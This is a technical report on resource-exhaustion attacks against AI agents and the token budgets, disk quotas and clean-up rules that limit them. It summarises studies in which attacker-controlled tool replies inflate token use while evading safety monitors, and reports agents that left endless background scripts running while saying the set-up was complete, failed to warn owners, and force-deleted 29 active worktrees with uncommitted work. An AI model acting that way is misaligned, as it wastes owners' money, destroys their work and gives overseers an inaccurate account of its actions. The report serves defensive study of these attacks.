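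The dollar figures are upper bounds because they assume cached input is billed at full price. If cached tokens cost a tenth of that, the strongest attack on Claude would cost about 21 cents instead of $1.01, and a normal request about 5 cents. The attack would still cost more than four times as much as a normal request. This comparison is loose, because the normal request was a comparable one, not the same task with an honest add-on.

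*Persistent Billable State* reports the most dramatic number, 14,293, which is a session's total input divided by the input of its first request. Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions across six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with an attacker who controlled the replies of a tool the owner had already set up. The ratio is easy to misread because it can be large without an attacker. The ordinary 100-step run described earlier has a ratio of 595 (11.9 million divided by 20,000).

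Attacked sessions cost a median of 72 cents and at most $3.40. Nine normal sessions each cost 2.5 cents or less, but they had a different task. In a matched four-step test, two types of attack raised the cost by only 19% to 31%, and a third didn't raise it noticeably.

The difference depends largely on how long the agent continues. On Llama-3.3-70B, the most direct attack ended within two turns in all nine runs. Another attack, which began with small, harmless-looking replies, used 17 times as much input relative to the first request. The main experiment did not measure whether the attacked tasks succeeded.

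### Filling memory and disk

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al., USENIX Security 2026) examines attacks that exhaust memory and disk space instead of tokens. The attacker is a remote user who can send ordinary requests through an agent's web interface. The researchers built a program that searches an agent's code for places where the agent stores data, then generates requests that make it store as much as possible. Using GPT-4.1 as the model, they found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. They counted an attack as successful if the agent stopped responding, so the study doesn't report how much the attacks multiplied costs or what share of tasks the agents completed.

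How an attacker can exhaust a resource depends on when the agent releases it:

- If the agent frees the memory after each reply, one request must use it all up, for example by making the agent load a huge file many times.
- If the data stays until the chat session ends, the attacker can keep adding to it within one session.
- If the agent never deletes the data, the attacker can add a little in each of many sessions.

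One of the agents limited each download to 30 seconds, which Luo and colleagues estimate at about 300 MB, and also limited the number of turns per session. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could fill the disk by repeatedly opening new sessions. About 34 such downloads would fill a 10 GB disk, the size the researchers used when a project stated no requirement. They gave each agent only the minimum hardware and offered it files of up to 30 GB. The tests show that limits were missing, but a larger server would take longer to fail.

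Attackers of this kind speed up a buildup of stored data that also happens by accident. In the five best-known agents, 62% of the places in the code that stored data permanently held developers' operational records, such as logs, and the other 38% belonged to tools, including those that download files. Logs and leftover files also caused many of the full disks in the user reports.

### Loops and storage in a live test

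In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to chat servers and the ability to run commands, then let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. In one case study, which involved two agents running on the model Kimi K2.5, someone who did not own the agents tried four times to start an endless loop.

1. One agent received a request to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
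2. The same agent then had to keep updating a file and watch it for staleness. It started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.
3. Two agents had to compare their recent projects. One of them treated its own messages as another agent's, but the exchange ended after about six minutes.
4. Both agents had to respond to each other's messages with a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

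The fourth attempt shows that two agents may not end a conversation on their own, but 60,000 tokens over nine days is very little. Even if all of them were output tokens at the Opus 5.5 price, they would cost $1.20. The scheduled overnight check described earlier sends at least 7.2 million tokens in eight hours.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that all four attempts used disproportionate resources, but that seems too strong for the first. The background scripts in the second attempt are more worrying. They don't call a model, so a token budget cannot stop them, and they can keep running after the conversation ends. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent listed wasted resources among the problems but left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

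A false alarm led to the experiment. The owner of two agents saw them replying to each other, assumed they were in an infinite loop, and took one down. It turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. A long exchange between agents is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop unless the record shows what started each message.

In the storage case, a researcher asked two other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to remember all of their conversations. Each agent kept a file that grew with every exchange, but the paper doesn't give its size. The researcher also sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and after ten of them the email server stopped working normally. The agents did not warn their owner.

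This is weak evidence about disk exhaustion. Ten attachments come to about 100 MB, or 0.5% of each agent's 20 GB of storage, so the limit was probably in the email service. Anyone can fill a small mailbox by sending large messages, whether or not an agent reads them. The growing memory file is closer to what could happen on a developer's machine, but it didn't come close to filling the disk in this test.

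### Why a correct answer hides the cost

Users usually judge an agent by its result, so they have little reason to read through its steps if the answer is right or the tests pass. A failed task prompts them to look at the record, and so would the recovery warning that appeared when the strongest attack on Claude failed in *Clawdrain*. *OTora*, a 2026 study of agents for web shopping, email and operating-system tasks, also found that an attack could increase the tokens used for reasoning by up to ten times while accuracy stayed close to normal.

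Automated monitors can miss these attacks too, because they often look for dangerous content. Zhou and colleagues asked the attacked model to check its own behaviour, and gave the full record of each run to two other models trained to recognise unsafe text. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The records contained nothing unsafe, and the long texts looked like a required part of using the tool. A filter for unusual wording also failed.

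Small cost increases are also hard to distinguish from normal variation. The attacks in Zhang and colleagues' matched test raised costs by 19% to 31%, which would often fall within the spread of the repeated coding runs discussed earlier. A threefold increase would stand out if the same task ran many times, but most coding tasks run only once.

What the user can see matters as well. Dong and colleagues point out that a chat window may show every tool call, while some terminal programs show only short progress messages. A scheduled run may show nothing until somebody opens the logs. In one attacked Gemini run, the agent made nine extra model calls and took 56 seconds longer. Someone waiting for the answer might notice that, but nobody would notice it overnight. (The study compared what each interface reveals and did not test whether people detected the attack.)

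Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who fills most of the available disk space and then stops. The next legitimate user reaches the limit and appears to have caused the failure.

### Defences and the work they block

Zhang and colleagues place their defences in the agent program, just before it sends the next request. The first defence replaces old tool replies with short summaries, using fixed rules instead of another model call. Four more stop the run if it uses too many tokens, a request suddenly grows, the agent makes too many tool calls, or estimated spending passes a limit.

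*Bounded Autonomy* relies on a controlling program that the agent cannot change. The program divides a task into fixed steps and gives each step one token budget, which retries do not renew. Before every model call, it reserves the most tokens the call could use. It confirms that a step is finished by checking records, such as a customer's order, instead of relying on the agent's report. If a step fails, the agent can draw on a shared reserve of 10% of the total budget, with at most three recovery attempts per run.

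| Attack | Defence | Tested by | Measured benefit | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulky content sent again | Summarise old tool replies | Zhang and colleagues | Keeping full replies cost 21–30% more | 21 of 24 tasks that needed the history succeeded |
| Bulky content sent again | Delete old tool replies | Zhang and colleagues | Keeping full replies cost 22–36% more | Only 4 of 24 such tasks succeeded |
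| Rapidly growing context | Stop after a sudden increase | Zhang and colleagues | Usually the first check to stop a replayed attack | Stopped 2 of 1,050 normal runs |
| Needless steps | Allow five tool calls in a row | Zhang and colleagues | Caught attacks whose context grew slowly | Stopped all 60 normal workflows of 8 to 12 steps |
| Costly model replies | Stop after $0.10 | Zhang and colleagues | Caught an attack that relied on long output | Stopped 7 of 60 normal workflows, and 9 of 24 in another test |
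| Bulky content sent again | Step budgets and recovery | Chen and colleagues | 22.5% fewer tokens | Success under attack fell from 57% to 43% |
| Oversized tool replies | Step budgets and recovery | Chen and colleagues | 76.9% fewer tokens | Success under attack fell by 3 percentage points |
| False errors | Step budgets and recovery | Chen and colleagues | 5.1% fewer tokens | Success under attack rose from 43% to 48% |

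The last three rows are for the model Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks, and their four checks together stopped all of them. Because these were recordings, the attacker could not react to being stopped. The researchers also constructed attack patterns to avoid the check for sudden growth, and the other checks stopped those after at most about 10 cents of spending. In live tests, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two.

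The limit on consecutive calls is the clearest example of a defence that disrupts too much legitimate work. It stopped all the longer legitimate workflows at the sixth turn. A revised version, which takes the growth of the context into account, stopped none of them and, in combination with the other checks, still caught all the recorded attacks. The fixed spending limit wasted nearly finished work in the second test, where it interrupted nine workflows that had each completed nine of their ten milestones. Letting the limit rise to as much as 16 cents as the agent made verified progress increased the number of completed workflows from 13 to 22 out of 24, but the larger budget alone might explain the improvement.

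When there was no attack, Chen and colleagues' system completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Both completed 76% with Qwen, while with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the system completed 86% and the unprotected agent 83%. The difference varied by area. With Qwen, for example, the system's success rate was 5 points lower in retail and 10 points higher in airline tasks, though the airline figure is based on only 20 tasks. Without the recovery reserve, the system's success rate across all strengths of attack would have been 21% to 31%, depending on the attack, instead of 55% to 64%.

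Luo and colleagues report that AutoGPT, one of the affected agents, now counters the disk attacks by limiting each download to 100 MB and each run's directory to 1 GB, and by deleting the directory when the task ends. They call such measures effective but don't report a measured benefit or the number of blocked tasks. They also warn that strict limits can stop an agent from downloading all the papers it needs for a literature review.

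Ordinary caps help against every attack that uses up tokens, but they don't necessarily detect one. When Zhou and colleagues capped tokens or tool calls, the attack still succeeded on most models and used as much of the remaining allowance as possible. A cap of $5 per run still limits the loss to about $5, which may be enough for the owner.

### How far the results apply to coding agents

None of these experiments measured a deliberate attack on Claude Code or Codex during ordinary programming work. The weakness clearly applies to both, since they also read outside material and resend their history, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

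The cost multiples measured on simple tool questions should not carry over to coding runs, which are already expensive. In Zhou and colleagues' largest result, the attack produced an average of about 90,000 output tokens, which cost $1.81 at Opus 5.5 prices. That would add about half to the bill for the 100-step coding run described earlier, which used $3.43 of cached input, not counting the cost of re-sending the new text. An attacker could cause more damage if the agent called the same tool repeatedly. But a coding agent can usually write scripts, and doing so greatly reduced the output in *Clawdrain*.

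Some coding agents already have partial protection. Claude Code saves very long command output to a file, which would weaken an attack that uses one oversized reply, at least when the text comes from a command. Small amounts of useless text spread across many replies would be too short to trigger this. Compaction would eventually shorten them, but the agent might continue with needless steps afterwards.

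The tested defences would also need different settings for coding agents. Zhang and colleagues' most relaxed preset allows 200,000 tokens per session, while an average SWE-bench Verified task uses about 4 million, so the preset would stop a typical coding run long before it finished. Chen and colleagues' approach requires someone to define the steps and the proof of completion in advance. That works for changing an airline booking, and perhaps for fixing a bug with reliable tests, but it is much harder for an open-ended request to improve a codebase.

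There is also no good estimate of how often such attacks happen. Zhang and colleagues explicitly leave out both their frequency and the attacker's motive. They surveyed 95 public MCP projects and found that only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard and only one had a cost limit. This is weak evidence of how well coding agents are protected, because tool servers made up much of the sample, and Zhang and colleagues argue that these limits belong in the agent program.

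## What disk quotas and clean-up rules can enforce

AutoGPT's developers responded to the disk attacks by limiting how much each run could store and deleting its files afterwards. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor rely mainly on clean-up rules that delete old worktrees after agents have filled them, whereas an operating system quota blocks any write that would exceed the limit.

### Clean-up rules in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

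| Product | When it deletes worktrees | What happens to unsaved work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | When a subagent finishes without changes, or after an age limit, 30 days by default | Keeps the worktree |
| Codex app | When there are more than 15, or when the user archives the conversation | Saves a snapshot first |
| Cursor 3.5 and later | When there are more than 25 on the machine | The documentation lists no exemption |

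According to Anthropic, Claude Code periodically deletes worktrees that it created for subagents and background sessions once they pass an age limit, but it skips any with changed or untracked files or unpushed commits. The same setting controls how long it keeps conversation history, and *I investigated the storage location and retention period* (tsukuboshi, 2026) gives the default as 30 days. These rules protect work, but they can let worktrees take up a lot of space. At the default limit, if ten subagents a day each leave a 5 GB worktree, 300 of them (1.5 TB) accumulate before Claude Code can delete the first.

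Claude Code doesn't delete worktrees from non-interactive runs on exit, so they can stay even longer. The sweep skips worktrees that a user requested at launch unless the session later moved to the background. A nightly script that requests a new worktree therefore adds one every night until somebody removes them. Reusing the same name avoids this, because Claude Code reopens the existing worktree. The sweep also doesn't run in the stripped-down "bare" mode for scripts, and it pauses if Claude Code can't determine the retention period, according to Anthropic.

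Codex's rule for deleting worktrees changed during 2026. An older version of OpenAI's documentation mentions four days and ten worktrees, but lists both, apparently by mistake, as reasons to keep a worktree. *Codex CLI Worktree Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the current system to February 27. Under this system, Codex keeps the 15 most recent worktrees it manages, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, and *Codex CLI Desktop Integration Patterns* (Vaughan, 2026) still gave a limit of about 15 in August. Codex won't automatically delete a worktree if its conversation is pinned or still running, or if the user has made it permanent. Thirty conversations running at once could therefore keep 30 worktrees.

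Cursor's clean-up rule has also changed. The employee who replied in the *Windows* thread said the defaults were 20 worktrees per workspace and a clean-up every six hours. In *Worktree lost when model switches*, a thread started by kmx, Cursor staff later added that clean-up also deletes the oldest worktrees once their total size passes 50 GB, but not any that are less than ten minutes old. Since version 3.5, according to Cursor's documentation, the limit has been 25 worktrees for the whole machine, and exceeding it starts a clean-up immediately. Cursor may also delete worktrees that the user made directly with Git.

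### Why these rules don't cap disk use

A limit on the number of worktrees doesn't limit their size. At 5 GB each, the 15 that Codex keeps would take up 75 GB. At 8.5 GB each, the size of the largest worktree in the *Windows* thread, they would take up 128 GB, and Cursor's 25 would take up 213 GB.

Cursor's 50 GB threshold measures size, but it takes effect only when a clean-up runs, every six hours. A program that writes 500 MB a second fills 500 GB in about 17 minutes. Even at 2 GB a minute, the rate users reported for Claude Code's saved output, 720 GB would accumulate between clean-ups. A new worktree also triggers an immediate clean-up, but a growing file doesn't.

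Deleting a file may not free its space immediately. On Linux and macOS, the system keeps a deleted file's data until every program using it has closed it, so the user in *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open* had to stop Codex as well as delete its log file. OpenClaw's documentation calls its storage limit for session records "a cleanup budget, not a guaranteed physical ceiling", because protected history and database space that OpenClaw can't yet reclaim may keep usage above the target.

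### When clean-up deletes current work

Stricter clean-up frees more space but increases the risk of deleting something still needed. In May 2026, Perry-Thistle reported losing worktrees that were still open, in *Cursor removes active worktree directories and then closes/crashes unexpectedly*. Cursor staff reproduced the bug and suggested turning off the size limit, allowing 100 worktrees and running the clean-up once a week. At 5 GB each, 100 worktrees take up 500 GB, so the workaround removes most of the protection against a full disk.

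Users were still reporting lost worktrees months later. In *Cursor deletes active git worktree regulary*, PlanB had already set the size limit to 200 GB, then 500 GB, to try to stop the deletions. It isn't clear that the size limit caused them. Cursor staff have confirmed at least two other faults that could destroy work. Archiving a conversation could delete its worktree within about 30 seconds, including uncommitted changes (*Archiving an agent deletes its worktree immediately*), and clean-up could delete branches that Cursor hadn't created (*Cursor's WorktreeManager force-deleted my git branch when cleaning up agent worktrees*).

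One user tried to make the clean-up less frequent by setting its interval to 720 hours. The timer can't count past about 596 hours, so the clean-up instead ran ten times within 200 milliseconds (*Cannot set cursor.worktreeCleanupIntervalHours greater than setTimeout's 32-bit limit*).

A model can also do the clean-up. Gaubert (2026), in *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree whose directory was already gone. Claude used `--force` to remove Git's remaining record of it, then pointed out that about 30 worktrees had accumulated and offered to remove the ones Gaubert no longer needed. Gaubert agreed, but Claude ran a loop that applied `--force` to every worktree, deleting all 29 active ones along with their uncommitted changes. The branches and their committed work survived.

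Without `--force`, the same loop would have done roughly what Gaubert wanted. Git would have removed the clean worktrees and refused to remove those with uncommitted changes. Gaubert was present and could have read the command first, but admits to approving commands on autopilot after weeks without trouble.

An agent that gets a disk-full error in an unattended run might try a similar clean-up, although this one wasn't a response to a full disk. It is safer to leave deletion to a fixed script that never forces removal. Blocking only the forced Git command isn't enough, because an agent can also delete the folders directly.

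Some safeguards need free disk space to work. Bernstein, a tool that manages worktrees for agents, writes a record of each worktree before deleting it. If the disk is too full to write the record, Bernstein cancels the deletion. This is a reasonable way to avoid unexplained losses, but it means clean-up has to start before the disk is full.

### How a disk quota works

A quota avoids the delay because the operating system checks it during the write. On Linux, the process works like this:

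1. An administrator turns on quotas for a file system (a disk or a section of one that the system manages as a unit) and sets soft and hard limits.
2. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a running total of the space and the number of files that count towards each limit.
3. When a program tries to write data that needs more space, the kernel compares the new total with the limits.
4. If the total is above the soft limit but below the hard limit, the write succeeds and a grace period begins, typically seven days. If usage is still above the soft limit when the period ends, the kernel refuses further growth as if the soft limit were a hard one.
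5. If the write would pass the hard limit, the kernel refuses it and returns an error, usually "Disk quota exceeded", which the program then has to handle.

The seven-day grace period gives a person time to tidy up, but it does nothing to stop a runaway loop the same night.

A limit on the number of files catches programs that write many small files. At the rate described earlier, the Codex crash records would reach a limit of one million files in about 18 days. The limit can't be very low, because the dependencies of one JavaScript project can contain tens of thousands of files.

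A per-user limit covers everything the user owns on the file system, in any directory. An agent that runs under the developer's account shares the developer's limit, so a runaway agent can stop the developer from saving a file. Running the agent under a separate account avoids this.

A limit on a directory tree covers everything inside it, regardless of who owns it. On Linux file systems such as ext4 and XFS, the administrator gives the top directory a number, called a project ID, which new files inside inherit. The kernel adds up the space used by all files with that number. When a tree reaches its limit on XFS, the error is "No space left on device", which can mislead an agent or a person because the disk may still have plenty of space.

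Directory limits have recently become easier to apply to background services. A talk at the Linux conference All Systems Go! (2025) described how systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, can set separate limits on a service's stored state, caches and logs. An agent running as a service could then fill its log directory without using up the space for its caches.

Linux control groups, which limit the resources of a set of processes, can limit how fast the processes read and write, but not how much disk space their files occupy. An agent limited to writing 20 MB a second can still fill 500 GB in about seven hours. *Highlights from systemd v258* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes how systemd can also limit the number of jobs running at the same time in one group. That could prevent fifty agents from starting together, but it doesn't limit the files that each one leaves behind.

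### Separate volumes and containers

A simpler option is to give agents a separate volume, a section of the disk with a fixed size and its own file system. Once a 100 GB volume is full, no user or program can add more data to it. On a Mac, the owner can similarly set a maximum size when creating a volume.

Moving only the worktrees to such a volume can be awkward. Claude Code won't create worktrees if their usual folder is a symbolic link, a pointer to another location. A user can attach a script that creates them elsewhere, but the periodic automatic clean-up skips worktrees made that way. Keeping the whole repository on the volume avoids both problems. Codex always puts its worktrees inside its home directory, whose location the user can set.

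Putting an agent in a container doesn't automatically limit its disk use. Docker, the most widely used container software, sets no size limit on each container by default. Users can set one only with certain storage set-ups, and it doesn't cover folders that the container shares with the host machine. With a 100 GB limit in place, the Cursor build caches that reached 1.08 TB would have stopped growing after about ten or eleven days, assuming their average growth rate.

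Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, usually enforces its storage limits by checking usage at intervals and shutting down anything over the limit. A fast write can therefore exceed the limit before the next check, and the shutdown also stops the agent's other work. Hosted services often set a fixed allowance instead. Cloudflare's *Increased disk space for Workers Builds* (2025) announced an increase from 8 GB to 20 GB per build, which would fit four of the 5 GB worktrees.

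### A quota that protected the machine but broke the agent

Many Linux systems keep temporary files in a memory-based file system called tmpfs. This is fast, but a program that fills the temporary directory also uses up the machine's memory. Since version 258, released in September 2025, systemd has by default limited each user to 80% of a memory-backed temporary directory. Brockmeier says this should stop one user from making the system unusable for others. Red Hat's *Backport support for Temporary Resource Quotas* gives the same reason for adding the limit to Red Hat's Linux distribution.

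This limit probably caused the errors in *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache*. The user's temporary directory had a capacity of 3.6 GB, 80% of which is 2.88 GB, and Cursor's cache had grown to about 2.9 GB. Shell commands failed with "Disk quota exceeded" even though 734 MB were still free. The cache size and the wording of the error both fit the limit, though the user didn't give a systemd version.

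The limit kept about a fifth of the directory free for other users and the system. But the cache had used up the user's whole allowance, so commands that needed only tiny temporary files failed. An agent in the same session could no longer rely on even simple commands. Deleting the cache reduced usage from 80% to 1% and cleared the error.

A higher limit would only have postponed the failure. The 40 GB build cache mentioned earlier is larger than the memory of many laptops. It would be better to keep the cache on disk with its own limit, so that a full cache can't block small temporary files. The user asked how to move the cache, but nobody in the thread offered a way. An administrator can adjust the 80% limit, but according to AlmaLinux's copy of the systemd manual, it has no effect on a temporary directory on an ordinary disk.

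### Confining an agent to 100 GB

Suppose a team wants to keep all of its agents' worktrees, caches and logs within 100 GB on a Linux server. The project is the one from the earlier example, with 5 GB per checkout once the agent has installed dependencies and built the code. One workable set-up is:

1. Create a 100 GB volume and a separate user account for the agents, with its home directory on that volume.
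2. Create three directories on the volume and give each one a hard limit: 65 GB for the repository and its worktrees, 20 GB for caches and temporary files, and 10 GB for logs and saved output. The remaining 5 GB is a reserve.
3. Configure the agent program and the build tools to use those directories, since many programs otherwise choose their own locations.
4. Limit the agents' account to 1 GB on the server's main disk, in case a program ignores the settings.

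The 65 GB directory has room for the main checkout and 12 worktrees, not counting Git's stored history. An agent that tries to fill a thirteenth worktree gets an error. A log growing at 2 GB a minute reaches its limit in five minutes, but the other agents can still edit files and commit their work. If a commit fails because the work directory is full, an administrator can temporarily allocate some of the reserve to it.

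If the build tools put their output on the main disk instead, and the team has skipped the fourth step, each checkout takes up only 2 GB of the volume. The 13 checkouts then use 26 GB, and the work directory looks less than half full. Another 39 GB of build output is on the main disk, where no limit applies. If the tools create new cache directories without deleting old ones, as Cursor did, that output keeps growing. A 100 GB limit on the project folder would not have limited the 891 GB cache described earlier.

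Limits can miss other data in the same way. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting* lists a location outside Codex's home directory for the Mac app's logs. Cursor also keeps a database outside the project, and one user found it had grown from about 3 GB to 97 GB in roughly 66 days (*State.vscdb grew from 3.1 GB → 97 GB (macOS)*). A limit on worktrees would also have missed the 442 GB cache folder that Willison examined.

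The 1 GB limit in the fourth step turns most of these escapes into visible errors. It can miss files that a background service writes for the agent under a different account, such as Docker's build cache, which normally belongs to the system administrator's account. The team can look for such gaps with the before-and-after comparison of free space described earlier, as long as it covers every volume. For stricter control, the team can make everything outside the 100 GB volume read-only for the agent, though services such as Docker would still need their own limits.

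### Using less space

Sharing dependencies between worktrees is often the easiest way to save disk space, and package managers such as pnpm and uv can do it through a shared package store. In the example with 20 worktrees, each has 1.5 GB of dependencies, which adds up to 30 GB. If they could all share one copy, total disk use would fall from 100 GB to 71.5 GB, most of it build output.

Another approach is to link a worktree's whole dependency folder to the one in the main checkout. PostHog's desktop app for coding agents has a setting for this, but Cursor advises against it because it can cause problems in the main checkout. If one agent upgrades a library, the change affects every worktree that uses the folder. Cursor recommends a fast package manager instead, which seems the better default when agents work in parallel.

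Copy-on-write can also reduce the space that build output needs. On file systems that support it, including Apple's APFS and many XFS set-ups, a copied file initially shares its data with the original, and the system stores new data only for the parts that change. Suppose a team copies the dependencies and build output from a finished checkout into 19 new worktrees, and the agents' builds then rewrite 1 GB in each. The first checkout takes up 5 GB, and each new worktree needs 0.5 GB for tracked files and 1 GB for changed build output. The total is 33.5 GB, compared with 100 GB for 20 full copies. The saving shrinks if the new location causes a build tool to rebuild everything.

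XFS counts every copy-on-write file towards a quota at its full size, so the 20 worktrees still count as 100 GB. Many package managers share files through hard links, which are several names for the same stored file. XFS and ext4 don't allow hard links between directory trees with different project IDs, and no system allows them between volumes. In the 100 GB set-up, the shared library store therefore belongs in the same directory as the worktrees, because the package manager may otherwise make full copies.

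A team can also delete a worktree's dependencies and build output while keeping its source files. In the example, that frees 4.5 GB of every 5 GB without touching uncommitted edits. This is a better first response to a filling disk than deleting whole worktrees. A script should remove only specific folders, because deleting everything that Git ignores could also remove passwords and local settings that exist nowhere else.

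### Alerts on free space and growth

Quotas stop writes at a fixed point, but they don't explain why usage is growing or warn anyone about data outside them. For that, a monitoring program needs to check both the free space and how quickly it is falling. Dividing the free space by the growth rate gives an estimate of the time left. For a laptop with 150 GB free, the results differ enormously:

| Growth rate | Time until the disk is full | Warning time if the alert comes at 20 GB free |
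|---|---|---|
| 20 GB a day (Cursor worktrees) | 7.5 days | 1 day |
| 2 GB a minute (Claude Code output) | 75 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 500 MB a second | 5 minutes | 40 seconds |

A fixed threshold works well when disk use grows slowly. One Cursor user's free space kept dropping to zero, and their chat database had reached 41 GB. The user had Cursor write a Windows program that monitors disk space, sounds an alarm at a chosen limit and offers to delete temporary files and old chats (*Had to code a Windows app to deal with Cursor chats/temp files*). An earlier alert would probably have been enough in this case, because the user was at the computer and could decide what to delete.

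For an unattended run, an alert based on the estimated time until the disk fills is more useful. If a program writes 500 MB a second to a disk with 150 GB free, a monitor that checks every minute would find 30 GB used at the first check and four minutes left. Nobody is likely to respond to an email that quickly at night, so the monitor should pause the agent and any programs it has started. Pausing keeps their state in memory and gives someone a chance to free space before a write fails. But the estimate can be badly wrong when growth comes in bursts. A large build may write 10 GB in a minute and then stop, so a monitor that reacts to a single reading would interrupt a lot of normal work. Averaging over several minutes reduces these false alarms but leaves less time to stop a very fast write, so a hard quota is still necessary for that case.

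## Tests of token and spending limits

The exact price of a model call is unknown until the call finishes, so software that limits spending can either add up costs afterwards (a post-call check) or set aside the highest possible cost beforehand (a pre-call reservation). Post-call checks let spending exceed the budget, while reservations refuse some calls that would have fitted within it.

### What each limit covers

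Many settings limit something other than money. The examples below use the Opus 5.5 prices from earlier.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | The number of model calls | The price of each call. The earlier 100-step run cost $3.43 with a working cache and $59.50 with a slow build at every step |
| Tokens per reply | The output of one call | The number of calls, and the input that each one sends again |
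| Tokens per run | All the tokens that the program counts | The mix of tokens. A million output tokens cost $20, a million cached reads 20 cents |
| Money per run | The estimated cost of one run | The number of runs that a script starts |
| Requests per minute | The speed of spending | The total. Ten requests a minute at 5 cents each cost $240 in eight hours |
| Money per account and month | The whole bill | The timing. One run can use up the month's money overnight |

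In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) compared eight toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight could limit steps and running time, but none had a built-in monetary budget.

Some token limits do not cap spending. For example, OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex sets a limit of 64,000 tokens for automatic compaction. When the context reaches that limit, Codex summarises the conversation and carries on.

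### How far a post-call check can overshoot

A post-call check adds the cost of each response to a running total and allows another call as long as the total is below the budget. Suppose the budget is B and no call costs more than m. If the total is one cent below B when the agent sends its next call, spending can reach almost B + m. If k agents share the budget, all of them may have a call in progress at that moment, so the ceiling is almost:

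B + k·m

The possible overshoot depends on the cost of the most expensive call rather than the average one. At step 100 of the earlier example, the input for a call costs about 5 cents if the cache works and $1.09 if it has expired. Four agents at this step with a shared budget of $5 would normally overshoot by 20 cents at most. If all four caches have expired during slow builds, the agents can spend $9.36 in total.

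The formula also gives the budget for a chosen maximum loss. An owner willing to lose at most $10 on these four agents would need to set the budget at $10 − 4 × $1.09 = $5.64, or slightly lower to allow for output tokens.

Limits that rely on billing records can also take effect too late, because the records lag behind the spending. If the agents spend r dollars an hour and the records are D hours behind, spending can exceed the limit by r·D dollars. The stuck agent described earlier, which sends a 5-cent request every ten seconds, spends $18 an hour, so a 15-minute delay would add $4.50. With twenty such agents and a six-hour delay, the extra cost would be $2,160. A limit on requests per minute helps because it keeps r down.

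### Khan's comparison with a single agent

Khan tested several kinds of limit on a retry loop reproduced from a LangGraph bug report. Khan's own software, written in Rust, estimates the most each call could cost and refuses the call if the budget can't cover that amount. Otherwise, it subtracts the amount from the budget before the call and returns the unused part afterward.

The first test used Claude Sonnet 4 with a cap of 2 cents. Khan ran each set-up 30 times. The three set-ups with only step limits and the two with post-call checks exceeded the cap in every run, but the reservation software never exceeded it.

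A second test used three other models and a cap of 0.54 cents, with ten runs for each combination. The figures show average spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Post-call check in the agent program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
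| Post-call check in a LiteLLM proxy | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation (Khan's software) | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The largest figure, 1,395%, corresponds to about 7.5 cents. Khan acknowledges that the step limits were never meant to control spending, and included them because some users had relied on them for that purpose. A lower step limit would have produced a smaller overshoot. But choosing one is hard because the cost of a step varies by model. In the AutoGen row, four turns cost a third of the cap with one model and nine times the cap with another.

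The post-call checks look worse than they would in normal use because the cap was so small that one call could use much of it. With a $5 budget and 5-cent calls, one extra call overshoots the budget by 1%. For a single agent with a budget of that size, I expect a post-call check to be good enough unless one call is unusually expensive.

The reservation software stayed within the cap partly by refusing useful calls. Its 0% with Claude Haiku means it refused even the first call, so the agent did no work. In another of Khan's tests, with somewhat different settings, the same model ran without a cap and finished by itself after spending the equivalent of 66% of the cap.

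A reservation also prevents overspending only if the estimate is high enough. A Python simulation of the same method used a cruder estimate and spent 168% of the cap with Claude and 153% with Llama. When Khan gave a four-line Python counter the Rust software's estimate, the counter, like the software, had no overshoots in 30 runs. For a single agent, then, the benefit comes from reserving the money, not from the choice of programming language.

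Most of these runs used a setting that makes a model's replies nearly identical each time, so 30 runs are closer to one repeated run than to 30 separate tests. A set of 160 runs with more varied replies from two models is better evidence. In those runs, the reservation software never let usage exceed the limit and never wrongly refused a call.

### Three subagents and one budget

Subagents make the timing problem worse through the race condition described earlier. If three subagents each see $10 left in a shared budget and start a $6 call before any has recorded its spending, together they spend $18.

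A reservation changes the order:

1. The first subagent reserves $6, which immediately reduces the balance to $4.
2. The other two ask for $6 each, and the software refuses.
3. The first call finishes. If it cost only $3, the software returns the other $3, and the balance rises to $7.
4. One of the waiting subagents can now reserve $6.

Spending stays within $10 if each subagent checks and reduces the balance in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two subagents could both read $10 before either reserves anything. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes the second subagent wait until the first has updated the balance.

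Khan tested this race 30 times for each design, using three subagents on Claude Haiku 4.5. The amounts below are in thousandths of a cent. In every row but the last, a call cost 23 and the software reserved 31 for it.

| Design | Cap | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock (Python) | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
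| Separate share for each subagent (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate share for each subagent (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 overshoots demonstrate the mechanism, but not how likely it is in real use. The version without a lock overshoots whenever three calls together cost more than the cap, so a cap of 69 would have hidden the fault. The last row is weak evidence because its calls cost only 1 each, so three would have fitted under the cap even without a lock. It does show that the lock allowed one reservation at a time.

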